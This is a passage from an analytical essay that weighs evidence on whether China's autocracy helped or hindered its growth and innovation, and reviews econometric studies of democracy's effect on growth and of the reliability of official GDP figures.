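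The government also needs less information than a Soviet planner did. A local official who knows his area can choose how to raise growth, and Beijing only has to measure the result. It can block his promotion if protests get out of control, which gives him a reason to deal with grievances Beijing has never heard of. When he fails, citizens tend to blame him, and they trust the central government much more than the local one.

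Censorship works partly because most people don't try to get round it. Yuyu Chen and Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked websites, and nearly half never used them. Students whom the researchers also encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement ended, so the lack of interest came partly from never having seen it. The state also posts hundreds of millions of comments a year to draw attention away from awkward subjects. In her Chatham House article, Lind uses Margaret Roberts's terms for these tactics, "friction" for making information harder to reach and "flooding" for drowning it out.

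Yang thinks the Party has traded some control for information, but has also found new methods that give it more of both. If a messaging service deletes a message on its own servers, the sender may never know, and so has less reason to watch what she writes next time. The state can then learn what she thinks while keeping it from everyone else.

The outbreak of COVID-19 showed how much of the problem remained. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new infection. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and officials didn't confirm publicly that people were infecting one another until 20 January. China had a national system for reporting diseases directly to the centre, but local officials were still afraid to report bad news.

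### Smart authoritarianism

Lind's *Autocracy 2.0* (2025), which shares its title with Yang's paper, focuses on innovation. She argues that the Party escaped the king's dilemma by adapting. It trained engineers and scientists, let them join international research networks, kept prices and the currency stable for investors, and welcomed foreign firms that brought technology with them. It allowed a private sector, commercial media and improving universities to exchange ideas under its supervision. It replaced open violence with selective pressure, often applied before a protest could start.

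As evidence, Lind cites the industries in which Chinese firms lead the world or compete with the leaders, including electric vehicles, clean energy, telecommunications, drones and high-speed rail. She expects robotics and biotechnology to follow. She finds the same combination of inclusive economic policy and restrained repression in Singapore and the Gulf monarchies.

Bequelin doubts that repression in China is restrained. The United Nations has concluded that the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, and the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the state uses surveillance to repress people earlier, without reducing repression overall. Bequelin also points out that a government can loosen control safely only if it can see where trouble is coming from. China's openness may therefore depend on its security apparatus, which a poorer autocracy couldn't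 easily copy.

Another problem is that "smart" can become a label for any autocracy that succeeds. The theory can predict outcomes only if Lind identifies which policies are smart before anyone knows whether they worked. She partly does this by emphasising schooling, openness and stable money. That emphasis also implies that China should do worse as Xi Jinping brings more of the economy under security policy, and she accepts that this is starting to happen.

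### Inventing and improving

Lind also cites China's entry into the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, which the UN's intellectual property agency announced (WIPO, 2025). China kept tenth place in 2026, behind Switzerland, Sweden, the United States, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Finland and Denmark, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World’s Most Innovative Economies*.

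Eight of the ten are electoral democracies, but they are also rich, and rich countries usually score well. China stands out because it is poorer. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) ranks it first in its income group, while Switzerland leads the high-income group. Liu (2026), a reporter for the state news agency, writes in *保持全球前十 全球创新指数折射中国创新活力* that WIPO's chief economist, Carsten Fink, said China ranks far above what its income per person would lead one to expect. But India, a democracy, and Vietnam, a one-party state, have innovated above their level of development more consistently than any other countries.

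The index is poorly suited to settling an argument about regimes. Some of its roughly 80 indicators measure inputs to innovation, including the rule of law and the quality of regulation, so a country gets credit for good institutions whether or not they produce any inventions. WIPO cautions in *GII 2025 results* (2025) that changes in method affect comparisons over time, so a move of one or two places means little.

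WIPO also ranks clusters, the urban areas where innovation is concentrated. China has 25 of the top 100 and the United States has 20, according to IPWatchdog's *China Outshines U.S. With More Top Innovation Clusters* (2026). The Shenzhen–Hong Kong–Guangzhou area ranks first, but it is very large, and when WIPO adjusts for population, San Jose–San Francisco and Cambridge, England, lead.

Lithium iron phosphate batteries are an example of process innovation. Researchers at the University of Texas identified the material in the 1990s, and A123 Systems, a company founded by MIT researchers, tried to build a business on it. A123 went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese firm bought most of its remaining assets. The batteries are cheap and safe but store less energy for their weight than nickel-based ones. The Chinese firms BYD and CATL found ways to fit more cells into the same space and mass-produce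 them, and carmakers around the world now use them. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries.

Americans can fairly be credited with the invention, but A123, which had access to it and worked in a liberal democracy, still failed. Much of the money and most of the industrial power went to the firms that made the batteries cheap. This example refutes the necessity version of the frontier claim if leading means making a technology best and cheapest, as China does with batteries, but not if it means inventing the technology first.

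Lind concedes that China has been weaker at science-based invention, and Bequelin mentions mRNA vaccines and AI chatbots as technologies that began elsewhere. The gap is closing in some fields. In 2016 China launched the first satellite for quantum communication experiments. In 2024 the Chinese company Akeso reported a trial in which its lung cancer drug, ivonescimab, kept the disease from getting worse for about 11 months, against about 6 for Keytruda, one of the best-selling drugs in the world. The trial took place entirely in China, and later trials elsewhere need to test whether patients also live longer.

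### Do democracies innovate more?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge grows when people are free to criticise it, which suggests that democracies should have an advantage.

Carl Henrik Knutsen argued in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run* (2015) that autocrats restrict civil liberties to stay in power, and that this slows the spread of new ideas through the economy. He tested the argument on countries around the world, with data for some going back to the nineteenth century, and found that total factor productivity grew faster in democracies.

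Yanyan Gao, Leizhen Zang, Antoine Roth and Puqu Wang reached a different result in *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?* (2017), which they present as a test of the "Popper hypothesis". They applied a method called difference-in-differences to patents from 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. If patents in a country that becomes democratic rise from 100 to 150 a year, while patents in similar countries that don't change regime rise from 100 to 140, only 10 of the extra patents count as democracy's effect, because the other 40 would probably have come anyway. Democracies had more patents on average, but becoming a democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or how original they were.

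One study measures patents and the other measures productivity. Patents record inventions, but a firm that adopts a foreign machine or reorganises its factory may have nothing to patent. Productivity includes the gains from those changes, so democracy may help ideas spread without producing more inventions. That would be a problem for both sides' arguments, since China is supposed to be good at spreading and improving technology but weak at invention.

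Gao and colleagues provide better evidence on what happens when a country changes regime, because other differences between countries are more likely to distort Knutsen's comparison. But most countries that democratised in those years had few patents before or after, and universities and firms can take decades to build. The result is therefore good evidence against a quick gain from elections, but weaker evidence on whether a country already at the frontier can stay there without free debate.

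### Because of autocracy or despite it

Bequelin's rival explanations for Chinese growth (good timing, a huge market and a rich diaspora) all have some merit. Hong Kong and Taiwan supplied most of the foreign investment in the early 1990s, along with managers who spoke the language and knew the export business. China joined the World Trade Organization just as Western companies were looking for cheaper places to make things.

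India also had a huge market, cheap labour and a large diaspora. Its income per person was similar to China's in 1990 but is now about a fifth of China's, so Bequelin's list can't be the whole explanation. India opened its economy more than a decade later than China, and Chinese workers were healthier and better educated when the reforms began, so the rest of the gap can't simply be credited to autocracy. Mao's government deserves some credit for the schools and clinics, but the Indian state of Kerala achieved similar results in health and education under elected governments, so dictatorship wasn't necessary for them.

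Comparing China with its own past is more useful, because the Communist Party ruled during the famine, the Cultural Revolution and the boom. Party rule alone therefore can't explain why growth took off after 1978, when people gained the freedom to farm for themselves, trade, start businesses and go abroad. The MIT economist Yasheng Huang goes further in *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2008). He argues that private rural firms did best in the 1980s, when politics was also at its most relaxed, and that the state turned against them in the 1990s in favour of the cities and its own companies.

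Autocracy could still have helped growth once markets were in place. It supplied the rural workers Bequelin describes, who had no bargaining power, and it let officials clear land for roads and factories over residents' objections. This made some projects faster and cheaper for investors, partly by leaving those workers and residents worse off. It is very hard to say how much growth autocracy added, since nobody can observe a democratic China with the same reforms. The evidence that autocracy didn't prevent Chinese growth is much stronger than the evidence that it caused that growth.

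### The crackdown on technology firms

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest up to then. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. They limited children to three hours of online games a week, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores just after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. New Oriental, a leading tutoring firm, dismissed 60,000 people.

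Some of these measures had reasonable aims. European and American regulators also pursue large technology firms, and many Chinese parents hated the cost of tutoring. But the tutoring industry, legal and growing in the spring of 2021, had largely disappeared by the autumn, and its owners had no independent court to turn to. Yang sees signs that investors became more reluctant to commit money, including in sectors the state had left alone.

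Acemoglu thought the damage would last. In an October 2022 essay for Project Syndicate, he argued that companies were concentrating on pleasing the authorities instead of innovating. He thought Xi's personality was only part of the reason, because a growing middle class threatened the Party's monopoly on power and any leader might have responded with greater repression, the most obvious option. With Yang and Jie Zhou, he also found that Chinese scholars were changing their research topics to please the deans and department heads who controlled their careers, and the evidence suggested that the quality of their research fell as a result.

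His wider claim that Chinese research was improving only slowly is doubtful. Two months before the essay appeared, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy reported that China had overtaken the United States in its share of the most cited 1% of scientific papers. Chinese scientists cite one another unusually often, which inflates that measure, but the rise is too large for this to explain all of it. He also wrote that China was lagging in AI, but by late 2025, according to Lind, companies around the world were adopting Chinese models.

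The government began to ease off in 2023. In July it fined Ant about 7 billion yuan, which ended the investigation, and published a 31-point plan to support private business. That December regulators proposed new limits on spending in online games. Shares in the two largest games companies fell by 12% and 25% in a day, and the proposal soon disappeared from the regulator's website. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and a law to promote the private economy came into force that May.

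Investors have reason to welcome the law, but the Party can easily change it. The reversal supports Lind's view that China's leaders adapt, since they noticed the damage and responded, but it also shows that the rules for private companies still depend on what those leaders want at the time. Firms making batteries, chips and robots had less to fear throughout because the state wanted their products. The crackdown may have changed the direction of Chinese innovation more than its amount.

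### Property, debt, ageing and productivity

The property slump, now in its sixth year, has done more harm than the crackdown. In 2020 the government limited borrowing by developers, who had run up huge debts, and in 2021 Evergrande, one of the largest, defaulted. The table gives official figures for 2026 from Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026) and the National Bureau of Statistics' *2026年1—9月份全国房地产市场基本情况* (2026).

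| Measure | Period in 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | January–September | +4.6% |
| High-tech manufacturing output | January–September | +14.3% |
| Retail sales of goods | January–September | +1.1% |
| Foreign trade in goods | January–September | +18.8% |
| Floor area of new homes sold | January–September | −13.8% |
| Floor area of new homes started | January–September | −25.4% |
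| Investment in property development | January–October | −21.6% |
| All fixed-asset investment | January–October | −8.1% |
| Investment in high-tech industries | January–October | +4.0% |

China is making far more robots and batteries than last year, but its people are buying only slightly more goods. The growth target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5.0%, the lowest in decades, according to AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts*. Some economists think true growth is well below the official rate.

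The slump also weakens the promises that Yang describes. Families with two-thirds of their wealth in housing have become poorer. Local governments used to raise money by selling land to developers, and AMRO (2026), a body that monitors Asian economies, reports that many now have to spend cautiously because those sales have collapsed. Officials who can't fund construction can't use it to compete for promotion. Loyalty to central policy has also become a much stronger predictor of promotion, and an anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 has targeted more than 4.7 million officials. In surveys from 2004 to 2014, most Chinese people said that hard work paid off, but by 2023 they were much less likely to say so.

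China's government, households and non-financial firms owe close to three times the country's annual output. Much of this borrowing paid for investment that now brings in less. China invests roughly 40% of its output each year, so each extra yuan of annual output came with four yuan of investment when the economy grew at 10%, and comes with eight at 5%. According to the IMF (2026), average consumer prices didn't rise in 2025. Without inflation to raise incomes and profits, debt is harder to repay.

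China is also ageing quickly. About 7.9 million babies were born in 2025, fewer than half as many as in 2016, and the population has shrunk every year since 2022. Birth rates are low in democratic South Korea and Taiwan too, so autocracy isn't the only cause. But from about 1980 to 2015 the state limited most urban couples to one child, and it kept the policy for years after demographers warned of the consequences. Chinese parents could not vote out the government responsible, as Indian voters did in 1977 after their government had sterilised millions of people, many under pressure.

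Productivity matters most for the growth claim. In *Economist Loren Brandt on China's Industrial Policy* (SCCEI China Briefs), Brandt says China's productivity grew by about 3% a year in the first three decades of reform and has stalled since the mid-2000s, despite enormous spending on research. If Brandt is right, the stall began well before Xi took power in 2012, so Xi's tighter control can't be the original cause.

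The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) attributes the stall in China's productivity to state-led, debt-funded investment and unwarranted support for favoured industries. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an IMF working paper, estimates that this support costs about 4% of GDP a year and lowers productivity by about 1.2%. At its earlier growth rate, productivity would have risen by that much in about five months, so misdirected subsidies explain only a small part of a stall that has lasted almost two decades.

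Some subsidies may raise productivity overall. Research summarised in VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* finds that cheap credit reduces efficiency within the industries that receive it but moves resources towards industries that would otherwise be too small. In the researchers' model, ending cheap credit would raise productivity losses in manufacturing from about 2.9% to 5.5%.

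China's growth has slowed while its output per person is still only about a quarter of America's, so the usual slowdown as economies catch up, which China's defenders can cite, probably doesn't fully explain it. South Korea's output per person was also about a quarter of America's in the mid-1980s, and its economy grew by 8 or 9% a year for another decade. Part of the difference is that South Korea's workforce was growing and China's is shrinking. The rest is what Acemoglu and Robinson would expect, though China has also had a property bust, which can slow growth in a democracy too. Japan stagnated in the 1990s after property and share prices collapsed and left its banks with bad loans.

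Lind accepts that the problems are serious and that the sceptics may be right, but she replies that people have underestimated China before. Many thought that anger over COVID controls would endanger the regime, or that the cost of cleaning up pollution would hold back growth, and neither happened. She therefore thinks other governments should plan for a China that grows more slowly but remains a major economic and military power.

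That is sensible advice for a defence ministry, since a country of 1.4 billion people can be a formidable rival at a quarter of American income. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that China has found a way to become as rich as the leading democracies without their institutions. To become that rich, China needs its productivity to start growing again, and the success of its best manufacturers hasn't yet been enough to restart that growth.

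## Statistical tests of whether democracy raises growth, 1990s to 2026

China's record can't show whether democracies grow faster on average. For years, economists who compared many countries found little benefit from democracy. The American economist Robert Barro wrote in 1997 that more political rights "do not have an effect on growth", and in 2005 the political scientist John Gerring and his co-authors found that democracy's effect on growth over the previous five decades was "negative or null". In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues quote both conclusions and reject them, estimating that becoming a democracy eventually makes a country about 20% richer than it would otherwise have been. Other economists using their data have since estimated gains of between 4% and 26%.

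### Why most growth miracles are autocracies

Someone choosing a political system needs to know how likely an autocracy is to grow fast. The popular case for autocracy cites China, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, which all grew extraordinarily fast without democracy. But these examples indicate how likely a fast-growing country is to be an autocracy, and the two probabilities can be very different.

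*Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly 2011) starts from two findings from earlier research, that autocracies and democracies grow at about the same rate on average and that growth varies much more among autocracies. If both are true, most of the fastest growers will be autocracies even if autocracy does not raise growth.

Suppose the world has equal numbers of democracies and autocracies, and both groups grow by 2% a year on average. Growth rates in each group follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 percentage points among democracies and 4 among autocracies. About 16% of the autocracies will then grow faster than 6% a year, against about 2% of the democracies, so autocracies will make up 87% of the countries growing that fast. Yet any given autocracy has only a 16% chance of growing that fast, and the same chance of shrinking by more than 2% a year.

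Many autocracies have been disasters. Prospect lists Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe, Joseph Mobutu's Zaire and North Korea under the Kims. The NYU DRI blog post *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* adds that "for every Lee Kuan Yew, there is a Jean-Bédel Bokassa", the ruler who crowned himself emperor of the Central African Republic. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of autocrat a country will get, so calling Lee a good autocrat and Bokassa a bad one doesn't answer the objection.

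### Do good rulers explain the spread?

An autocrat faces fewer limits than a prime minister, so a wise one can do more good and a foolish one more harm. The economist Mancur Olson suggested why some autocrats might behave well. A ruler who expects to stay for decades resembles a bandit who settles in one place and lets his victims prosper so that he can keep taking a share, while a ruler who expects to fall soon takes everything at once. But as the political scientist Stephen Haber objected, many autocrats who lasted for decades seized a great deal of property anyway.

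In 2005 Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such a death has little to do with the economy, whereas a coup or an election defeat often follows a recession. Growth changed after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. Mao's death in 1976 is the best-known case.

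Easterly considers this the most rigorous evidence for benevolent autocrats, but he thinks the shifts were too small and too brief to explain the growth miracles. In his own data, growth varied far more within a leader's time in office than between leaders, especially in autocracies. Fast growth also tended to fade back towards the average while the same leader was still in office. In later work, Easterly and Pennings found that some celebrated autocrats did contribute a lot to growth, but that less famous leaders regularly outranked them, and that the ranking often changed when they used different growth figures. They concluded that average growth during a leader's tenure is a very poor measure of what the leader contributed.

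Dani Rodrik offered a different explanation in 2000, that democracies handle economic shocks better. When export prices collapse, elections and parliaments give the losers a way to bargain over who bears the loss instead of fighting. Of the explanations Easterly compared, this one fitted best. But autocracies also tend to be poorer, depend more on commodity exports and fight more wars, and once he controlled for such differences, autocracy no longer reliably predicted unstable growth. The stability of democracies also came almost entirely from long-established ones, so a country's first free election is unlikely to bring it soon.

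A wider spread in growth rates does harm even when the average is the same. An economy that grows by 10% one year and shrinks by 6% the next is 3.4% larger after two years, while one that grows by 2% in both years is 4.0% larger. People close to starvation can lose far more than that difference in a bad year, and the worst outcomes might matter even more with advanced AI.

### Comparing a country with its own past

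In Acemoglu and colleagues' data, which cover 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, average income per person was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in nondemocracies. That gap doesn't show democracy's effect on income, partly because democracies are more likely to survive in rich countries, as Przeworski and Limongi found.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore concentrated on countries that changed. Their data contain 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. They estimated this equation:

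y(c,t) = β·D(c,t) + γ₁·y(c,t−1) + γ₂·y(c,t−2) + γ₃·y(c,t−3) + γ₄·y(c,t−4) + α(c) + δ(t) + ε(c,t)

Here y is the logarithm of GDP per person in country c and year t. D is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 if it isn't, so β is democracy's immediate effect. The country fixed effect, α, absorbs everything about a country that stays the same, such as its climate or colonial history. The year effect, δ, absorbs anything that affects all countries equally in a given year, such as a world recession. ε is whatever remains unexplained.

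The four terms with γ control for GDP in the previous four years, because GDP dips on average shortly before a country democratises. Dictators often fall during economic crises, as the Argentine junta did in 1983 and Suharto did in Indonesia in 1998. Researchers who look only at growth rates may therefore credit democracy with a recovery that would have happened anyway, while those who compare the level of output before and after democratisation may blame it for a slump that began under the dictator. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier studies disagreed.

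They found that democracy raises GDP per person by 0.787% in the first year. The coefficients on past GDP add up to 0.963, which means, roughly, that 96.3% of any gain carries over into the next year, when democracy adds another 0.787%. The gain after two years is then 0.787 × (1 + 0.963) = 1.54%. It keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps towards

0.787 / (1 − 0.963) = 0.787 / 0.037 ≈ 21%.

With all four lags treated separately, the gain reaches about 17% after 25 years, or roughly 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year. That would be a large benefit for any country, but it is small compared with the differences in growth between countries, so the result is consistent with 9% growth in autocratic China.

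The result depends on the assumption that countries about to democratise were not already on a different economic path from others with similar recent GDP. Countries often democratise at the same time as their neighbours, as many did in Latin America in the 1980s, and such a regional wave can push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economic prospects. As a check, Acemoglu and colleagues used only the changes in democracy that these waves predict, and found a gain of about 25% over 25 years.

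They also found no sign that democracy holds back poor countries, which counts against Lee Kuan Yew's advice to establish order first, though the benefit seemed larger where more people had been to secondary school. They are less sure how democracy helps, but their evidence points to more investment, better schooling and health care, economic reforms and less unrest.

The 21% estimate is limited evidence about liberal democracy and China, for two reasons. Its definition of democracy was broad enough to include Bangladesh, Nepal and Kyrgyzstan in 2010, so the estimate is mostly about competitive elections. Also, China was an autocracy and the United States a democracy in every year from 1960 to 2010, so the estimate comes from countries that switched, such as Argentina and South Korea, most of which were far from the technological frontier.

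### Why the estimates range from 4% to 26%

The estimated long-run gain depends heavily on the 0.037 in the calculation above. With the same immediate effect, the gain would be 26% if that number were 0.03 and 16% if it were 0.05. Much of the later argument is about how long a change in GDP lasts.

The model estimates a separate constant for every country. With only a few years of data, each constant absorbs some of the random variation in those years, which makes GDP look less persistent than it is. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected this bias in data on 147 countries from 1987 to 2009. One of their methods splits the years in half and repeats the estimate on each half, where the bias is about twice as large because there are half as many years. If the true value is 10 and the full data give 8, the halves should give about 6. Doubling the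 full estimate and subtracting the average of the half estimates then recovers the true value (2 × 8 − 6 = 10). Their corrections raised the estimated long-run effect of democracy on GDP from 16% to about 26% with one standard estimator, and from 21% to between 25% and 26% with another.

The correction matters less over longer periods. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (Czarnowske and Stammann, 2020) applied a similar correction to the full 1960–2010 data and got 22%, hardly different from the original estimate.

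Czarnowske and Stammann were mainly concerned about the year effects, which assume that a world shock changes every country's output by the same percentage. A rise in the oil price, for example, helps Kuwait and hurts Japan. If the countries hit hardest by such shocks were also more likely to change regime, the original estimate of democracy's effect would include the effect of the shocks. When they allowed for one unobserved shock that affects each country to a different degree, the long-run gain fell to 12.3%. With two such shocks it was 17.0%, and with three it was 18.5%. All three results remained statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them if democracy had no effect.

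Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, made a more basic objection. The original model assumes that all countries have the same long-run growth rate, so their paths are parallel apart from temporary disturbances. But South Korea and Zaire were not on parallel paths. The model therefore has to treat South Korea's rise as one enormous departure from the common path, which makes departures appear to last for decades. When Pesaran and Smith let countries benefit to different degrees from worldwide technological progress, each country has its own trend, and output returns to that trend much faster.

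This explains why their estimate of democracy's immediate effect rises while the long-run effect falls. In their simplest model with separate trends, the immediate effect is 0.947%, up from 0.787% in the original. But 16.4% of any gap between output and its trend now closes each year, instead of 3.7%, so the long-run effect is only 0.947 / 0.164, or 5.8%. Half of a temporary gain would be gone after four years in this model, compared with about 18 in the original.

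| Estimate | Immediate effect | Share of gap closed each year | Long-run effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 0.79% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 7% to 35% |
| Chen and colleagues, fixed effects with bias correction | 2.27% | about 9% | 25.9% | 8% to 44% |
| Czarnowske and Stammann, one uneven shock | 0.52% | 4.2% | 12.3% | 1% to 24% |
| Pesaran and Smith, separate trends | 0.95% | 16.4% | 5.8% | −1% to 13% |
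| Pesaran and Smith, separate trends and speeds | 1.29% | 21.8% | 5.9% | 0% to 12% |
| Pesaran and Smith, only countries that changed regime | 1.50% | 34.8% | 4.3% | −2% to 10% |

Pesaran and Smith's estimates are not statistically significant, or only barely, but that doesn't mean they found democracy to be useless. Every estimate in the table is positive, and a gain of 8 to 10% fits inside every range. (The studies share most of their data, so this agreement is weaker than it would be among independent studies.)

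Separate trends for each country are more realistic, but they may hide part of democracy's effect. Pesaran and Smith point out that institutions may influence how open a country is to new ideas, and so how much it gains from technological progress. If a long period of democracy raised a country's trend in this way, their model would count part of that benefit as the country's own trend. Their estimate is therefore good evidence that switching to democracy brings no quick 20% gain, but weaker evidence about the effects of a century of free institutions.

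They also compared 100 countries and found higher output in those that better protected investors from expropriation. This fits both the commitment problem and Singapore, which scores well on courts but badly on elections. But a comparison between countries can't rule out that wealth paid for the better courts.

A single average may also hide large differences between countries. Koumou and Tsyawo (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units*, instead compared Benin, which became a democracy in the early 1990s, with neighbouring Togo, which did not but shares Benin's colonial past and currency. They estimate that without democracy Benin's economy would have been 6.4% smaller on average between 1993 and 2018. Because they used only one comparison country, Togo's own troubles affect the estimate. A long general strike paralysed Togo in 1992 and 1993, and European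 donors suspended aid, so part of the gap may reflect these disruptions, although the refusal of Togo's ruler to give up power was a major cause of both.

### A negative effect since 2001?

Acemoglu and colleagues' data end in 2010. Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, studied growth in 164 countries from 2001 to 2019 and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimate that one standard deviation more democracy, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, cuts annual growth by about 2 percentage points.

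They used instrumental variables, as Acemoglu and colleagues did with regional waves. This method requires an instrument, which is something that affects how democratic a country is but has no other connection to its growth. Suppose that countries where more European settlers died centuries ago are half a standard deviation less democratic today and grow one percentage point faster. If the deaths affect today's growth only through democracy, then half a standard deviation less democracy raises growth by one point, and a full standard deviation less raises it by two.

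Narita and Sudo took five instruments from earlier research, and without further controls these gave the following results.

| Instrument | Why it might affect democracy | Effect on yearly growth, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among European settlers | Europeans settled, and built freer institutions, where fewer of them died | −2.2 (0.3) |
| Population density in the 1500s | Settlers preferred thinly populated places | −2.3 (0.4) |
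| British legal origin | The type of law shapes how well it protects liberties | −1.8 (0.5) |
| Share of people who speak a major Western European language | It reflects Western European influence | −1.2 (0.9) |
| Crops and minerals | Some crops suited slave plantations, others family farms | −2.4 (0.5) |

Four of the five estimates are clearly negative, and the other one, fourth in the table, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect also remained negative when Narita and Sudo left out China and the United States, gave every country equal weight, or adjusted for how rich countries already were to allow for catch-up growth.

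The main objection is that the instruments probably affect growth in ways other than through democracy. A common language makes trade easier, and the legal system affects how firms borrow. The minerals in the last instrument include copper, whose price rose more than fivefold between 2001 and 2011, largely because of Chinese demand. That would have helped copper-mining countries under any regime. Narita and Sudo accept that none of their instruments is ideal, but reply that the flaws should push the results in different directions, so all five are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. This is a reasonable argument, but all five are closely related to where Europeans went and what they did there, so they may share a flaw that nobody has measured.

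The size of the effect is another reason to doubt the estimate. Mexico grew by about 2% a year in this period, so the estimate implies that a Mexico as democratic as Denmark would not have grown at all. Narita and Sudo put the difference in democracy between China and the United States at three standard deviations, which implies that the political system accounts for about six percentage points of the gap in annual growth. That leaves very little of the gap to be explained by catch-up growth from China's lower starting point, which alone should account for a large part of it.

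The negative effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis for 1981 to 2000. They conclude that democracy's effect on growth may have changed around the turn of the century. But China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its boom raised demand for raw materials and factory parts. The boom may have favoured things that autocracies do well, or just countries that happened to be autocracies. Either way, the negative effect should weaken now that investment in China is falling, and data from the 2020s can test this.

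Narita and Sudo found that democracies grew more slowly because they invested and traded less, not because their productivity grew more slowly. This fits the older view that autocrats are good at mobilising capital, though the Soviet record suggests that this advantage may not last. Narita and Sudo say their results aren't a general case against democracy, which may do better over longer periods and has value apart from growth.

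### What night lights show about official figures

All of these studies use GDP figures that come mainly from governments, and an autocrat can punish a statistician who reports bad news. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. In a democracy, opposition parties and journalists make it riskier for the government to exaggerate growth.

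In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official GDP figures with the light that satellites record at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and which governments can't easily fake. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures.

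Martinez checked many possible innocent explanations for the result, such as autocracies having fewer homes with electricity or more industries that produce a lot of output with little light. None accounted for it. In a 2018 draft, Martinez also reported that the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid and so no longer gains from looking poor. This timing is even better evidence of manipulation, because differences in industry or electricity supply wouldn't produce it.

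An exaggeration of this size compounds. If a country reports 9% growth when the true rate is 6.7% (9 / 1.35), its official output rises 31-fold over 40 years while its true output rises 13-fold.

False growth figures could explain some of Narita and Sudo's result, but probably not most of it. The most and least democratic countries in their data for 2000 are 3.3 standard deviations apart. At 2 points of growth per standard deviation, that implies a difference of 6.6 points. An autocracy that reports 5% growth when the truth is 3.7% exaggerates by 1.3 points, about a fifth of that difference. The same problem may make Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate of democracy's benefit too low, because when a new democracy stops exaggerating, its reported growth falls even if its real growth doesn't.

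### How far to trust China's figures

The 35% is an average over many autocracies, so simply subtracting it from China's growth rate would be a mistake. China may exaggerate less than the average because it has a large professional statistical office, or more because its officials compete for promotion on growth.

Senior Chinese officials have also doubted official economic data. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, then the Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, said in 2007 that GDP figures were "man-made". He preferred electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. In 2017 Liaoning's governor admitted that local governments in the province had faked their fiscal data from 2011 to 2014.

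For years, China's provinces together reported more output than the national total, because the National Bureau of Statistics adjusted down provincial figures it didn't believe. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song used tax records to test whether these adjustments were large enough. They found that the adjustments were sufficient until about 2008. After that, local officials exaggerated more but the bureau didn't increase its adjustments, so official figures overstated national growth by a little under 2 percentage points a year until 2016. That would make the 2016 economy roughly an eighth smaller than reported.

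Others have found no such bias, or a bias in the opposite direction. *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), by Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, also used night lights, but to decide how much weight to give indicators such as freight and electricity. It found no sign of the collapse that some investors suspected in 2015, and its growth estimates were higher than the official ones.

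*Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (2016), by Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu, may help reconcile some of these results. Families spend a smaller share of their budget on basics such as grain as they get richer, so changes in what they buy show how fast living standards are rising. By this measure, official figures understated consumption growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s. A government that prefers steady numbers will understate growth in some of its best years as well as overstate it in its worst ones, so the errors partly cancel out over several decades.

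China's long rise is not in serious doubt. In 1980 China generated about an eighth as much electricity as the United States, and it now generates more than twice as much. Other countries also keep their own records of what they buy from China. Even if true growth was 6.7% a year, few countries have ever grown so fast for so long.

Doubts about China's official growth figures matter more for recent years, when the reported rate is lower and an error of two percentage points is large enough to change the conclusion. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that China's economy grew by between 2.4% and 2.8% in 2024, while the government reported 5.0%. The American economy grew by 2.8% that year, so if Rhodium is right, China's economy was no longer catching up with it.

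## The case that AI suits autocracies, from 2016 on

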